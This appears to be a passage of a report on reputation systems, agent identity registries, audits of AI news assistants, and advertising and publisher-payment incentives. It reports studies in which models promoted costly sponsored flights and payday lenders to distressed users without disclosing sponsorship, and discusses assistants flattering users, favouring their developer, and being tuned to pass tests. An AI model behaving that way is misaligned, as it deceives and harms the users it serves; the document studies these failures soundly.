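The beta formula counts every rater equally. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, weights each rater by the rater's own reputation. Each agent *i* divides its trust among the agents it has had good dealings with, giving agent *j* the share *c<sub>ij</sub>*. The reputation of *j* is then

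$$t_j=(1-a)\sum_i c_{ij}\,t_i+a\,p_j$$

Here *p<sub>j</sub>* is a starting allowance that the system's designers give only to a few agents they already trust, and *a* sets how much the allowance counts. As with PageRank, every score depends on the others, so software repeats the calculation until the scores settle.

### Fake raters and fresh names

A Sybil attack easily defeats the beta formula. An agent with 9 good outcomes and 1 bad can create 100 fake customers, each reporting a good outcome, and raise its score from 0.83 to 0.98.

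EigenTrust resists this better. Suppose *a* is 0.15, the designers trusted only honest agents, and honest agents give 1% of their trust to a group of false identities that rate only one another. The group ends up with 5.4% of all trust, whether it has two members or two thousand. It can increase its share by deceiving honest agents into trusting it more. If they give it 10% of their trust, it ends up with 36% of all trust.

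A cheat can also abandon a damaged name. Under the beta formula, an agent with 3 good outcomes and 7 bad ones scores 0.33, and registering again would raise its score to 0.5. Friedman and Resnick (2001) showed in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that where new names are free, no arrangement can do much better than distrusting newcomers until they have built a record. This puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. Charging for names would reduce the problem, as would giving each person a single name that they can't replace.

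### When the product is information

An eBay buyer knows whether the parcel arrived, but the resident who asked about the tram doesn't know whether it will cost 240 million, which is why they asked. If the assistant requests a rating, the resident can only judge whether the answer was clear, quick and agreeable. Yang found that the quality of the cited outlets had no detectable effect on users' preferences, which suggests that such ratings would reveal little about reliability.

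The truth may also come out too late to be useful. Next year's budget will show what the tram costs, but by then the company may have replaced the model that gave the answer.

Even when a claim is known to be false, it may be unclear who is at fault, since the assistant may have accurately repeated a newspaper's mistake. A useful record would score the choice of source and the accuracy of the relay separately, because a developer would fix poor sourcing by choosing better sources and inaccurate relaying by improving the writing.

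A person with a good record is still the same person next year, but Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that an AI agent lacks a comparably stable identity. Its operator can change its instructions, tools or access rights without changing its name, many copies can run at once, and the same input can produce different outputs. They conclude that even if a credential verifies what an agent is, it can't guarantee what the agent will do.

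An agent with a long record can therefore keep a high score after it gets worse. Suppose an agent gets 990 of 1,000 claims right, and its operator then switches to a cheaper model that is right 90% of the time. After another 100 claims, the beta score is still 0.98. Counting only the latest 100 claims would give 0.89, which is much closer to the true rate but far less precise. Whoever keeps the record has to choose whether to include older claims, which came from a different system, or rely on a small sample from the current one.

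### How many checked claims it takes

An agent that is right 98% of the time makes twice as many errors as one that is right 99% of the time. To tell them apart, a tester needs roughly this many checked claims from each:

$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\times\frac{0.99\times0.01+0.98\times0.02}{(0.99-0.98)^2}\approx 2{,}300$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference between equally good agents to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the tester an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Larger differences take far fewer claims to detect. Telling 95% from 90%, for example, takes about 430 claims per agent.

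The figure of 2,300 claims is valid only if errors are independent, but in NewsBench they were clustered. If each answer contains 15 claims and the errors within an answer have a correlation of 0.1 (an invented figure), the tester needs 2.4 times as many claims, or about 5,600 from 370 answers.

Grading mistakes increase the number of claims that must be checked. If the grader wrongly marks 1% of true claims false, that number rises from 2,300 to about 3,900, even without clustering. A biased grader is worse, because checking more claims doesn't remove the bias. If the grader is one percentage point harsher on the better agent's style of writing, the measured difference between the agents disappears.

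No individual user could collect this much evidence. A tester who wanted separate results for ten subjects would need ten times as much, and would have to start again whenever the model changed.

### Credentials for agents

A track record has to be attached to something that other people can recognise. Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, describe one way to do this with digital signatures:

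1. The agent creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a shared ledger, under an identifier that it controls.
2. An organisation that knows the agent signs a credential, a statement about that identifier. It might say that the agent works for the city council.
3. When the agent meets another, it proves that it holds the secret key and presents its credentials.
4. The other agent checks the signatures and decides whether it trusts the organisation that issued them. It doesn't need to contact that organisation.

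The researchers built a prototype with two organisations and four agents running on OpenAI's models, and agents from different organisations could authenticate each other. Ordinary software created and checked the signatures, but the language models decided which steps to take. The tests revealed limitations in relying on the models alone for security.

An auditor could use the same kind of credential to certify a test result. The credential would be of little use unless it named the exact version tested and linked that version to the agent now answering. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) lists how to bind an agent's identity to its operator and model, among other things, as a question for future research.

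Part of the technology exists. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes "trusted computers", which use special hardware or cryptographic proofs to certify that a particular program produced an output from a particular input. If the certificate covered the model, users could detect whether it had been secretly switched for a cheaper one. The certificate could also show that the program had fetched a weather report from a named website, but not that the report was right.

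Most organisations are far from this. According to a figure Otsuka and colleagues cite, 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared access keys, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which agent did what.

### ERC-8004, a public registry

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, set out to help agents from different organisations find and trust one another, for tasks from ordering pizza to medical diagnosis. The standard has three registries:

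- **Identity.** Each agent gets a number and a link to a file describing what it does and where to reach it.
- **Reputation.** Customers post scores with labels for what they measure, such as "uptime" or "quality". They can link to evidence, such as proof that they paid.
- **Validation.** Independent checkers record whether an agent did a piece of work properly.

In the August 2025 draft, an agent that accepted a task also authorised the customer to leave feedback. The current version lets anyone rate an agent except its owner and authorised operators. The draft rule would have kept strangers out, but agents could have chosen friendly reviewers. Under the current rule, agents can't block feedback from critics or from people who falsely claim to be customers.

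Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *ERC-8004*, a later version of the standard, defines an agent's identity as a transferable token. Feedback is attached to the identity number, so someone who buys a well-rated agent presumably gets its reputation too.

The later text also suggests several kinds of checker for the validation registry. Some would be much more useful than others for an assistant that relays news. A checker that reruns the job might find the same bad page and approve the same mistake. Trusted hardware could confirm which program ran. Only what the text calls a "trusted judge" would compare the answer with the facts, as an auditor does.

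### What the registries contain

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every identity and reputation entry on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found no validation registry in operation.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
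| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Records without proof of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as possible Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left without feedback once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Across the three chains, only about 7% of the 173,473 registered agents had a valid file that declared a service. Most of the rest are placeholders, so the number of registrations is a poor measure of how many agents are working. Placeholders needn't be fraudulent, since a company may reserve identities before it needs them. One platform's account received 6,975 identities on Base and passed nearly all of them on to other addresses. Few of the registered agents would relay information. Among those with a usable description, between 0.2% and 7.3% offered data, research or analysis, depending on the chain.

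The standard makes evidence optional, so reviews without it aren't necessarily fake. Xiong and colleagues therefore looked at payments, and found that 93.8% of reviewers on Base had never sent the type of digital-dollar transfer that agents' customers normally use. Some may have used free services, but most of this feedback can't be traced to any purchase.

The researchers flagged reviewers as possible Sybils when their accounts received their first funds from the same source. This is a reasonable sign of common control but not proof, since a platform can fund accounts for many unrelated customers. The largest groups also moved from agent to agent, reusing the same scores and labels, a pattern that looks automated.

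Where other reviews remained for comparison, the flagged reviews had raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, and hardly changed it on Base. Much of this feedback may come from automated testing or bulk scoring rather than attempts to deceive customers. That doesn't make it more useful, because either way, it doesn't record a customer's experience.

*From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026) examined the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum. Only 67 declared a service, and 628 had any feedback. One reviewer wrote 645 of the 980 feedback records (65.8%), and only 18 agents had feedback from more than one reviewer. Nineteen agents had a description, a service, feedback and a registration on another blockchain.

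These figures reflect a launch-day rush more than a mature market. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026), which supplied the data, covers 10,000 agents that people registered within 7.7 hours on 29 January, although the feedback runs until April. Liu's software could read the description files of only 72 agents, so it may have missed services that some of the others offer. However, the broader study by Xiong and colleagues found the same pattern months later.

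EigenTrust would have little usable data here because it needs raters who have reputations of their own. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* finds that most feedback comes from ordinary accounts and that agents rarely rate one another.

### One record can move a score

The reputation registry has a function that averages an agent's scores. It accepts almost any number, so an attacker who wants to move an average from *m* to *τ* after *n* ratings can do it with one rating of

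$$(n+1)\,\tau-n\,m$$

The most-rated agent that Xiong and colleagues found had 1,552 ratings, averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. Even this agent had fewer than 2,300 ratings, the number of checked claims needed to tell 99% accuracy from 98%.

If software capped each rating at 100, an attacker would need several ratings of 100 to raise a well-established score, but most agents have few ratings. The typical agent would need only one more rating of 100 to bring its average to 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents would need five or fewer. Posting a rating on Base typically costs $0.0027, while the typical agent there had received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times as much.

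Honest reviewers can also distort the average, or leave it with no clear meaning, because the standard sets no common scale. Some scores labelled "review" ran from 0 to 5, while others ran from 0 to 100. On Base, 730 records labelled "revenues" contained numbers above 100, apparently amounts of money.

ERC-8004 wasn't designed to use the raw average as a measure of trust. The standard warns that unfiltered feedback is open to Sybil attacks, makes users choose which reviewers to count, and leaves complex scoring to outside services. This is a fair defence of the design, but Xiong and colleagues reply that the services expected to rate reviewers don't exist yet.

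They recommend a fixed scale for each label, proof of a real transaction, and a limit on each reviewer's influence. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. They also suggest replacing the average with the median, which an attacker can fully control only by supplying about half the ratings. The median alone helps little, since rated agents have only two to seven ratings on average and an attacker can buy more for a few cents.

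These changes would make the registry much better at recording whether customers were satisfied, but they wouldn't help customers recognise that they had paid for and believed a false answer.

### Limiting the loss

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) assumes that some dishonest agents will get through, and limits how much money they can take. In this system, an agent extends a fixed amount of trust, measured in dollars for example, to each agent it has reason to trust. It can pay a stranger only through a chain of agents with enough unused trust at every link.

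Suppose only two trust links run from honest agents to a group of cheats, each with a limit of $10. Honest agents can then have at most $20 at risk to the group at any time. The cheats can create thousands of identities and claim unlimited trust in one another, but every payment from an honest agent to the group must still pass through one of those two links.

When an agent pays $5, the system sets aside $5 of trust on each link in the chain, so nobody else can use it. If the buyer is satisfied, the system restores the trust and adds a direct link worth $5 from the buyer to the seller. If the buyer complains, the system destroys the trust it set aside. If the buyer gives no feedback, the system restores the trust after a time limit but adds no new link.

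A new seller can buy trust by paying a non-refundable fee to one of a few "trust roots", agents that the system assumes are honest. The seller receives trust equal to the fee. A cheat who wants $10 of trust this way must first spend $10, so creating a new identity after each fraud is no longer profitable. An honest newcomer can start selling without a long period of distrust.

In a prototype test based on Ethereum transactions and artificial data, honest agents' exposure stayed within the limit against up to 10,000 false identities. Authorising a common payment cost about $0.04 to $0.21, which is reasonable for a $20 report but not for a one-cent search.

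The protection depends on the roots being honest and on buyers recognising bad service. An assistant might pay another agent $5 for the tram figures, receive plausible but invented ones, and report that it was satisfied. The system would then increase the trust in that seller. The protection also limits only the payment at risk, and a voter who acts on a wrong deadline can lose far more than the price of the answer.

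### Tracking statements and testing for honesty

Forethought proposes "reliability tracking", which would replace customer ratings with checks of what someone has said. Software would collect a person's or organisation's public statements and sort a sample of them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would compare the factual claims with primary sources, the predictions with later events and the promises with what the speaker did. Users would see separate scores, which might show that someone is reliable on one subject but regularly overpromises on another.

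Forethought mainly has pundits, politicians and executives in mind, but the method also suits AI assistants. Assistants are harder to track in one way, because their answers are mostly private. Whoever runs a tracker would need users to donate conversations, as in Amani and colleagues' study, or would have to put questions to the assistants directly.

The cost of checking claims is manageable if many people share the results. Forethought estimated in 2025 that checking one statement could take thousands of tokens, at roughly 1 to 10 cents per thousand with a high-quality model. At 5,000 tokens each, checking 2,300 claims would cost $115 to $1,150. That is too much for one reader but cheap for a public record of a major assistant.

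Forethought suggests scoring vague claims by averaging over their plausible meanings. On controversial subjects, users could choose which sources to trust, although a partisan user could then get a partisan score. Speakers might protect their records by saying only safe things or deleting statements that turned out wrong, so the tracker would have to record those habits too. Someone with a low score could sue, and Forethought thinks an open method would help the tracker's operator defend against the lawsuit.

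Its proposal for "epistemic virtue evals" applies specifically to AI systems. An eval is a standard test of an AI system, and these would cover honesty and good judgement as well as factual accuracy. Several of the tests reveal faults that a list of past answers would not:

- **Flip tests** change one detail that shouldn't matter. A tester might ask an assistant to assess the same safety lapse at its own developer and at a rival, then compare the answers. Another version changes the user's apparent opinion, to see whether the assistant flatters people.
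- **Calibration tests** check whether an assistant is right as often as its stated confidence implies. They use scoring rules that reward honest probabilities. Under one such rule, the penalty is the squared distance from the truth, and lower is better. If an assistant is right 70% of the time, saying "70%" costs 0.21 on average and saying "90%" costs 0.25.
- **"Pedantic mode" tests** list everything that a careful reader could take an answer to mean, then check each meaning against the sources. A statement that is literally true but easily misread loses points.

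Flip tests are especially useful for detecting whether an assistant favors its developer, which accuracy scores don't measure. An assistant could make no false statements and still describe its developer's failures more gently than a competitor's.

### Audits as track records

Neither proposal exists as a complete service. Repeated independent audits are the closest working equivalent and already use several of the proposed methods. NewsBench checks claims much as a reliability tracker would. Vykopal and colleagues ran a kind of flip test by putting the same claims to assistants twice, once as a sceptic and once as a believer.

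Audits avoid many weaknesses of customer ratings. The auditor chooses the graders, so fake customers can't add scores. The graders check each answer against the facts instead of relying on whether it sounded right. The auditor can also record the date and the model version. Every assistant gets the same questions, so none can improve its record by attracting easy ones.

Between the BBC's two audit rounds, the share of answers with a significant issue fell by 14 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 22 points. The assistants had very probably improved, but samples of a few hundred answers are too small for a repeated audit to detect a change of one or two points.

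NewsBench has more than 30,000 claims from each model, which is enough to detect small differences between models. Its main limitation is the reliability of its AI judge, so spending more on grading would improve the record more than asking more questions.

Continuity is a bigger problem, because audits that use different questions each time, like the election tests of June and October 2026, can't show whether an assistant has improved. An auditor could solve this by repeating some questions in every round and adding new ones about current events. The auditor should also test the apps the public uses.

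Audits concentrate on a few famous products. This makes sense when most people use those products, but it leaves out the small agents that registries such as ERC-8004 are meant to serve. For these agents, a credential from a paid auditor may be more realistic than public testing, although the auditor would depend on the agent's owner for income.

### When developers tune to the test

Once a test affects sales, developers have a reason to prepare for it. Suppose an assistant is right on 90% of 1,000 published questions, and its developer corrects the other 100 answers one by one. The assistant now scores 100% on the test but still gets only 90% of other questions right.

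Preparing for a test can be useful. Forethought argues that developers can improve what they can measure, so a test of honesty could help them build more honest systems. If the questions are a fair sample of what people ask, improving the assistant may be the easiest way to raise its score.

An auditor can distinguish the two by asking new questions alongside the old ones. If an assistant scores 99% on the old questions and 91% on equally difficult new ones, the gap suggests how much of its progress came from preparing for the old questions. News suits this method because no developer can train a model on a council vote before it happens. Suzgun and colleagues' daily questions worked this way, although a developer could still tune a model to their multiple-choice format.

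Fresh questions don't help if the measure is wrong. For example, an assistant can make fewer false claims by making fewer claims overall, as Chaganti found when removing unsupported claims from summaries. Forethought suggests changing evaluation methods from time to time, which makes any one measure harder to exploit but also makes results harder to compare over the years.

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns of a more serious version of this problem. Where nobody can easily check the truth, developers might train powerful tools towards the wrong target without noticing. AI judges may not solve this, because an error in the first judge can affect every system that developers train or grade with it. Factual news questions, such as how a vote went, are relatively safe because someone can look up the answer. It is much harder to judge whether a summary of a long political dispute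 is fair, and an assistant trained to satisfy its graders might learn to be persuasive rather than fair.

### When early leaders keep trust they no longer earn

Forethought also describes "trust lock-in". People adopt tools they trust and come to trust tools that many others have adopted. An early leader can therefore keep its position after better alternatives appear, especially if people ask it which tool to use. It might recommend itself for commercial reasons or because its owner has a political agenda.

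Some reputation formulas would make this worse. A long record changes slowly, as in the example of the agent that switched to a cheaper model, and EigenTrust gives the most influence to agents that already have good reputations. Old evidence should therefore lose weight over time, and a major change of model should start a new record. Since a new version often resembles the last, the old evidence may still be relevant, so an auditor could start the new record from the old score but give it the weight of, say, 100 claims instead of 10,000.

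Audits also help newcomers build a track record. A start-up that relies on customer ratings may never get enough of them, but an auditor can check 2,300 of its claims as quickly as 2,300 of the market leader's. The start-up still has to prove itself, but it can do so by taking a test instead of waiting through years of distrust.

The auditor can also become locked in if everyone relies on one organisation's results. Forethought recommends open systems that outsiders can inspect, so that people can use evidence to settle disputes over which tools deserve trust. For an audit, this would mean publishing the retired questions and the graded answers, so that critics could regrade the answers. Forethought also suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money focus on evaluating other people's tools, which can cost less than building their own.

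## Who pays the assistant, and who pays the source

An audit can show that an assistant often makes mistakes, but the company that runs it decides how much to spend on reducing them. That decision depends partly on who pays. Subscribers and advertisers pay the company, and the company may pay the publishers whose work it uses. None of these payments rewards accuracy directly, so their effect on accuracy depends on what each side can observe.

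### When honesty pays

A company could cheat its users, for example by secretly taking money to favour a source, or by saving money by having the assistant read previews instead of whole pages. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) explains why sellers often resist such temptations. A buyer who discovers the cheating stops buying, so a seller who profits from repeat customers has a lot to lose.

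Suppose that cheating a subscriber brings the company a one-off gain of *g*, that the subscriber is worth a profit of *v* per month, and that the subscriber has a chance *p* of noticing and leaving. Let *δ*, the discount factor, be the value today of a dollar of profit expected next month. The future profit is then worth *δv* + *δ*²*v* + …, or *δv*/(1−*δ*), and honesty pays as long as

$$g\le p\,\frac{\delta v}{1-\delta}$$

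If *δ* is 0.9 and *v* is $5, the future profit is worth $45. Cheating is then profitable only if it brings in more than $4.50 when the chance of detection is one in ten, or more than $0.90 when it is one in fifty. Paying for an assistant therefore protects subscribers only where they notice errors.

The formula depends on profit rather than price. If a $20 subscription costs $19 to serve, the company makes only $1 from it and has little to lose. Under a flat monthly fee, each extra search also costs the company money but brings in no extra revenue, so the company has a reason to skimp wherever subscribers can't tell.

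Published audits make cheating riskier. A subscriber who spots a problem alone may be the only one to cancel, but a newspaper story can lead thousands to cancel. If an auditor exposed secret payments and 2% of ten million subscribers left, the company would lose 200,000 subscriptions at $45 each, or $9 million.

The same reasoning applies to free users, who bring in advertising revenue until they leave, but each is worth much less. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ChatGPT's advertising revenue at $1 billion a year in August, with more than a billion weekly users. That is less than a dollar per user per year, although many users saw no ads and the revenue was growing quickly. An advertiser might also pay to influence the answer, which would increase the gain from cheating.

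### Subscribers may pay for what they expect to hear

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) showed that a news outlet may slant its reports even when its customers want the truth and pay for it. Customers who can't check a report judge the outlet partly by whether the report fits what they already believe. This is reasonable, because an accurate source will agree with well-founded beliefs more often than an inaccurate one.

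Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that the tram extension will go over budget. The reader also thinks an assistant is equally likely to be excellent (always right) or useless (answering at random). If the assistant predicts an overrun, the reader should now think it excellent with a probability of

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8+0.5}\approx 62\%$$

If it predicts no overrun, the probability falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or 29%. The assistant loses credibility by giving an unexpected answer, even a correct one. A company that depends on renewals therefore has a reason to favour the answers its subscribers expect.

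The incentive reverses when customers find out the truth. If the tram comes in on budget, the reader should think there is a 67% chance that an assistant that predicted this is excellent, and should be certain that one that predicted an overrun is useless. This is why audits and track records are valuable, especially on subjects where readers would never learn the truth by themselves.

An assistant could take this kind of slanting further than a newspaper can, because a newspaper prints one edition for all its readers, while an assistant writes a separate answer for each user and may remember what that person thinks. In *OpenAI's 2026* (Arnould, 2026), Varun Shetty, who runs OpenAI's media partnerships, describes an assistant that deeply understands a user's preferences, goals and habits. An assistant could use that knowledge to give better answers or more agreeable ones. The subscription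 fee creates no incentive to favour better answers, but flip tests, which change only the user's apparent opinion, could distinguish the two.

### Ads below the answer

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads may appear for adults on the Free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. Plus and the more expensive plans have no ads. Free users can turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages a day and lose some tools, such as image generation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns.

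Under OpenAI's stated rules, ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. A separate system chooses the ads, based partly on relevance and partly on advertisers' bids, and displays them below the answer with a label. Advertisers can't see conversations or change what ChatGPT writes. OpenAI also accepts no political advertising and keeps ads away from conversations about politics and health. If it follows these rules, a question about an election earns it no ad revenue, which removes one reason to slant the answer.

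Users have to take most of this on trust, because they can't inspect either system. OpenAI's *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT* (2026), the Romanian edition of its announcement, includes a March update reporting no effect on "consumer trust metrics". This suggests that the ads didn't put many people off, but it isn't evidence that the answers stayed independent, since users would be unlikely to notice if they hadn't.

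The option to turn ads off would allow a better test. An auditor could put the same questions to free accounts with and without ads, then compare how often the answers recommended an advertiser. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% would take about 3,800 answers from each group. The test would still miss any slant that affected both groups, for example if OpenAI had trained the model to favour advertisers in every answer.

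### What models do when told about a sponsor

Experiments on sponsorship have tested a different arrangement, in which the company tells the model about a sponsor in the system prompt. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the 23 models it tested recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with ten open models and two older OpenAI models, running each test 100 times per model.

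In the first test, a user wanted to fly to Mumbai and the model could offer a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a comparable one for $500 to $700. In the second, the user asked to book the cheaper flight, and the researchers recorded whether the model brought up the sponsored one anyway. In the third, the model had instructions to promote payday lenders, who make short-term loans at high interest, and the user described being in financial distress.

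| | Ten open models, average | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | 47% | 61% | 45% |
| Raised the sponsored flight when the user had chosen the other | 42% | 11% | 79% |
| Of those answers, did not clearly disclose the sponsorship | 72% | 55% | 71% |
| Promoted a payday lender to the user in distress | 96% | 100% | 100% |

The models varied widely, and the open ones recommended the sponsored flight between 17% and 81% of the time. The researchers had explicitly told the models to promote the payday lenders, so that result is the least surprising, although it sounds the most alarming. They also counted any answer that named a lender, but a manual check found that very few did so only to warn against it.

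These results show that many models will serve a sponsor's interests if their operator asks, usually without making the sponsorship clear. An assistant's independence therefore depends on its operator's instructions, which users don't normally see. An operator could use the same method to favour a publisher it has a contract with, though neither study tested that. The results also don't show that ChatGPT's ads affect its answers, since OpenAI says it keeps the ads apart from the model.

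Users could defend themselves effectively by asking for a neutral comparison table first. When they did, the open models recommended the sponsored flight only 1% of the time, and the OpenAI models never did. The table presumably works because it puts the two prices side by side. A reader with several accounts of a council vote has no equally simple number to compare.

Maier and colleagues also found that auditors can easily get such measurements wrong. In an early version of their test, the model grading the answers used up its word limit on hidden reasoning and returned no verdicts. The measured rate for sponsored flights was 4.7%, while the original study implied about 65% for the comparable model. An auditor who trusted the lower figure would have reported that the model was nearly immune to sponsorship.

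Other forms of influence are harder to find because the answer never mentions a product. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes how an assistant could change its emphasis to suit an advertiser, or suggest follow-up questions that lead towards a purchase. No single sentence would be an advertisement, so there would be nothing to label. An auditor would need to know what the assistant would have written without the commercial interest, which is difficult to establish because its answers vary from one attempt to the next.

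Serving ads, even openly, may slightly reduce the quality of an assistant's answers. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing models to include ads in their answers lowered their scores on some benchmarks by about 2%. Those models are now old, and placing ads outside the answer, as OpenAI does, should avoid the problem.

### A paid chatbot and a label for subscribers

In June, NewsGuard (2026) launched NewsGuard AI, a news chatbot funded by its readers. The chatbot draws only on about 12,000 sources that the company has rated as reliable, and NewsGuard promises half of the chatbot's revenue to the publishers it cites. The service started free, and NewsGuard plans to ask only the most frequent users to subscribe, at $6 a month.

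This design prevents some kinds of laundering. The Kalamazoo Beacon, for instance, could not have appeared in an answer until NewsGuard had given it a passing score. The company also has no advertisers to please. However, an assistant can still misreport what a good newspaper says, and the company's launch announcement gives an error rate for rival chatbots (35% on controversial topics) but none for its own.

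NewsGuard also has a new conflict of interest, because it pays publishers it rates and relies on some of them to find subscribers. Selected partners keep half the revenue from readers they introduce, and the first partners include The Atlantic and the libertarian magazine Reason. A low rating would now exclude a publisher from this income, and NewsGuard could lose a sales partner. This doesn't mean its ratings are biased, but it gives outsiders more reason to compare its partners' scores with other raters' scores.

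Google uses payment as a sign of which sources a reader trusts. Stein and Zaidi (2025), in *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships*, announced that Google would highlight and prioritize links from a user's news subscriptions, first in the Gemini app and later in AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational search. A related feature, Preferred Sources, lets people choose outlets to see more often among the top stories in ordinary search. By December 2025, people had chosen nearly 90,000 sites, and they clicked on a site twice as often after choosing it.

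A subscription is hard for a site like the Beacon to fake, because someone has to pay for it. Counting subscriptions also favours local papers that have loyal readers but little standing elsewhere. Still, people may subscribe to a paper because it agrees with them, as Gentzkow and Shapiro would predict. The label shows that the reader already trusts the source, not that the source is right. Most people also subscribe to few or no news outlets.

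### Four ways to pay a publisher

In Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies*, Doug Leeds, who co-founded a collective that licenses publishers' work, describes the web's "implied contract": search engines used a little of a site's content and sent readers to the site, where the publisher could sell advertising or subscriptions. Shetty acknowledges that people who see an answer are less likely to click than people who see only a link, so publishers now want money as well as visitors.

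Rijo (2026), in *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page*, summarises a guide to the methods in use, which are as follows:

| Method | Example | What triggers payment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct licence | News Corp and OpenAI, reportedly over $250 million in five years | A contract | Most of the money goes to large groups |
| Pay per access | Cloudflare, from $0.001 a page | An AI company's crawler fetches a page | The company can fetch a page once and reuse it in many answers |
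| Pay per use | Reach, a British newspaper group, and Amazon | The assistant summarises or displays content | The publisher may have to accept the company's count |
| Revenue share | NewsGuard AI | The product earns money, and its owner divides it | The owner decides how much each publisher contributed |

*Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports the Reach deal, and also that Meta will pay News Corp up to $50 million a year. *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (Digital Content Next, 2026) notes that pricing is not standardized and that publishers often can't see how AI companies use their work. Two newer schemes are meant to reach smaller publishers.

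**Google's AI contribution pilot** pays publishers when their content "significantly" contributes to an answer in Gemini, AI Overviews or AI Mode. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that Google had approached at least dozens of publishers by September, and that small and medium-sized ones were more interested. Participants see a monthly sum on their dashboard, but no explanation of how Google calculated it.

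The Internet Licensing Collective is a nonprofit that licenses many publishers' work together. *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the collective launched in November with more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and platforms. Its first customer is Yahoo, which licenses the work for an assistant called Scout. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) explains that Yahoo pays one fee for all the content, and that the fee depends on revenue, so a small start-up could also afford to join. Leeds, the co-founder, wouldn't disclose the amount.

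Each publisher's share depends on how Scout uses its work. Deck (2026), summarising the same article for Nieman Lab, quotes the example of an assistant that displays detailed election results and credits the Associated Press. That use might earn more than using an article only for fact-checking. The collective keeps a percentage to cover its costs, as music-licensing societies do. It charges no membership fee, according to WAN-IFRA's *RSL's AI use compensation plan for news* (2026).

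### What each payment rewards, and how to game it

Under a fixed licence, a publisher earns the same whether the assistant uses one article or a thousand. It therefore has no reason to publish pages in bulk, but it has no extra reason to be accurate either. Fixed licences also reward bargaining power, which favours publishers with expensive lawyers. The Brazilian newspaper Folha, for example, settled its lawsuit against OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement, an option that a two-person local site doesn't have.

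Paying publishers per page rewards them for the number of fetches, so a publisher could split one article over five pages and collect five fees. The sums are small. A million fetches at Cloudflare's minimum price would earn $1,000 before Cloudflare takes its share. If covering a council meeting costs a local paper $200 (an invented figure), AI companies would have to fetch the report 200,000 times at that price to cover the cost.

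Google's scheme comes closer to rewarding usefulness, but it requires Google to work out which pages influenced an answer, which is the problem of strict citation faithfulness. Even if Google solved it, publishers couldn't check the result. Google keeps the formula secret, which makes the scheme harder for publishers to game but also prevents them from detecting underpayment. Davies and Guaglione report that critics see the pilot more as legal cover than as a meaningful source of income.

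The collective's rules reward publishers whose work an assistant displays and credits. If a publisher's share depends on how often its work is used, it can increase that share by adding pages. Suppose ten publishers share $1,000 and each has 100 uses, so each gets $100. One of them then publishes enough AI-written pages to gain another 500 uses. It now has 600 of 1,500 uses and gets $400, while the other nine get about $67 each. The collective could limit this by excluding AI-written pages, but detection software misses many of them.

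On the other hand, a single fee for all the content removes the assistant's incentive to avoid paid sources. An assistant that pays for each use saves money whenever it picks a free page instead, and the Beacon's operator would gladly have supplied articles for free. In the honesty condition, each per-use fee raises the gain from using a worse source. Yahoo pays the same under the collective's licence whichever member it uses or credits, so it has no financial reason to hide a source or replace it with another member's article. Using free pages from outside the collective would not reduce Yahoo's bill either.

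Payment based on citations has a further weakness, because assistants don't cite everything they use, and the publishers of uncited pages would earn nothing.

Paying more for accurate work is difficult to arrange. A contract could withhold payment for any article that the publisher later corrects, but publishers would then have a reason to avoid making corrections. A better rule would adjust payments according to an independent audit of a random sample of articles, but the collective would then have to take on much of the work of rating publishers and many of the resulting disputes.

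### Licences and blocks decide which outlets readers see

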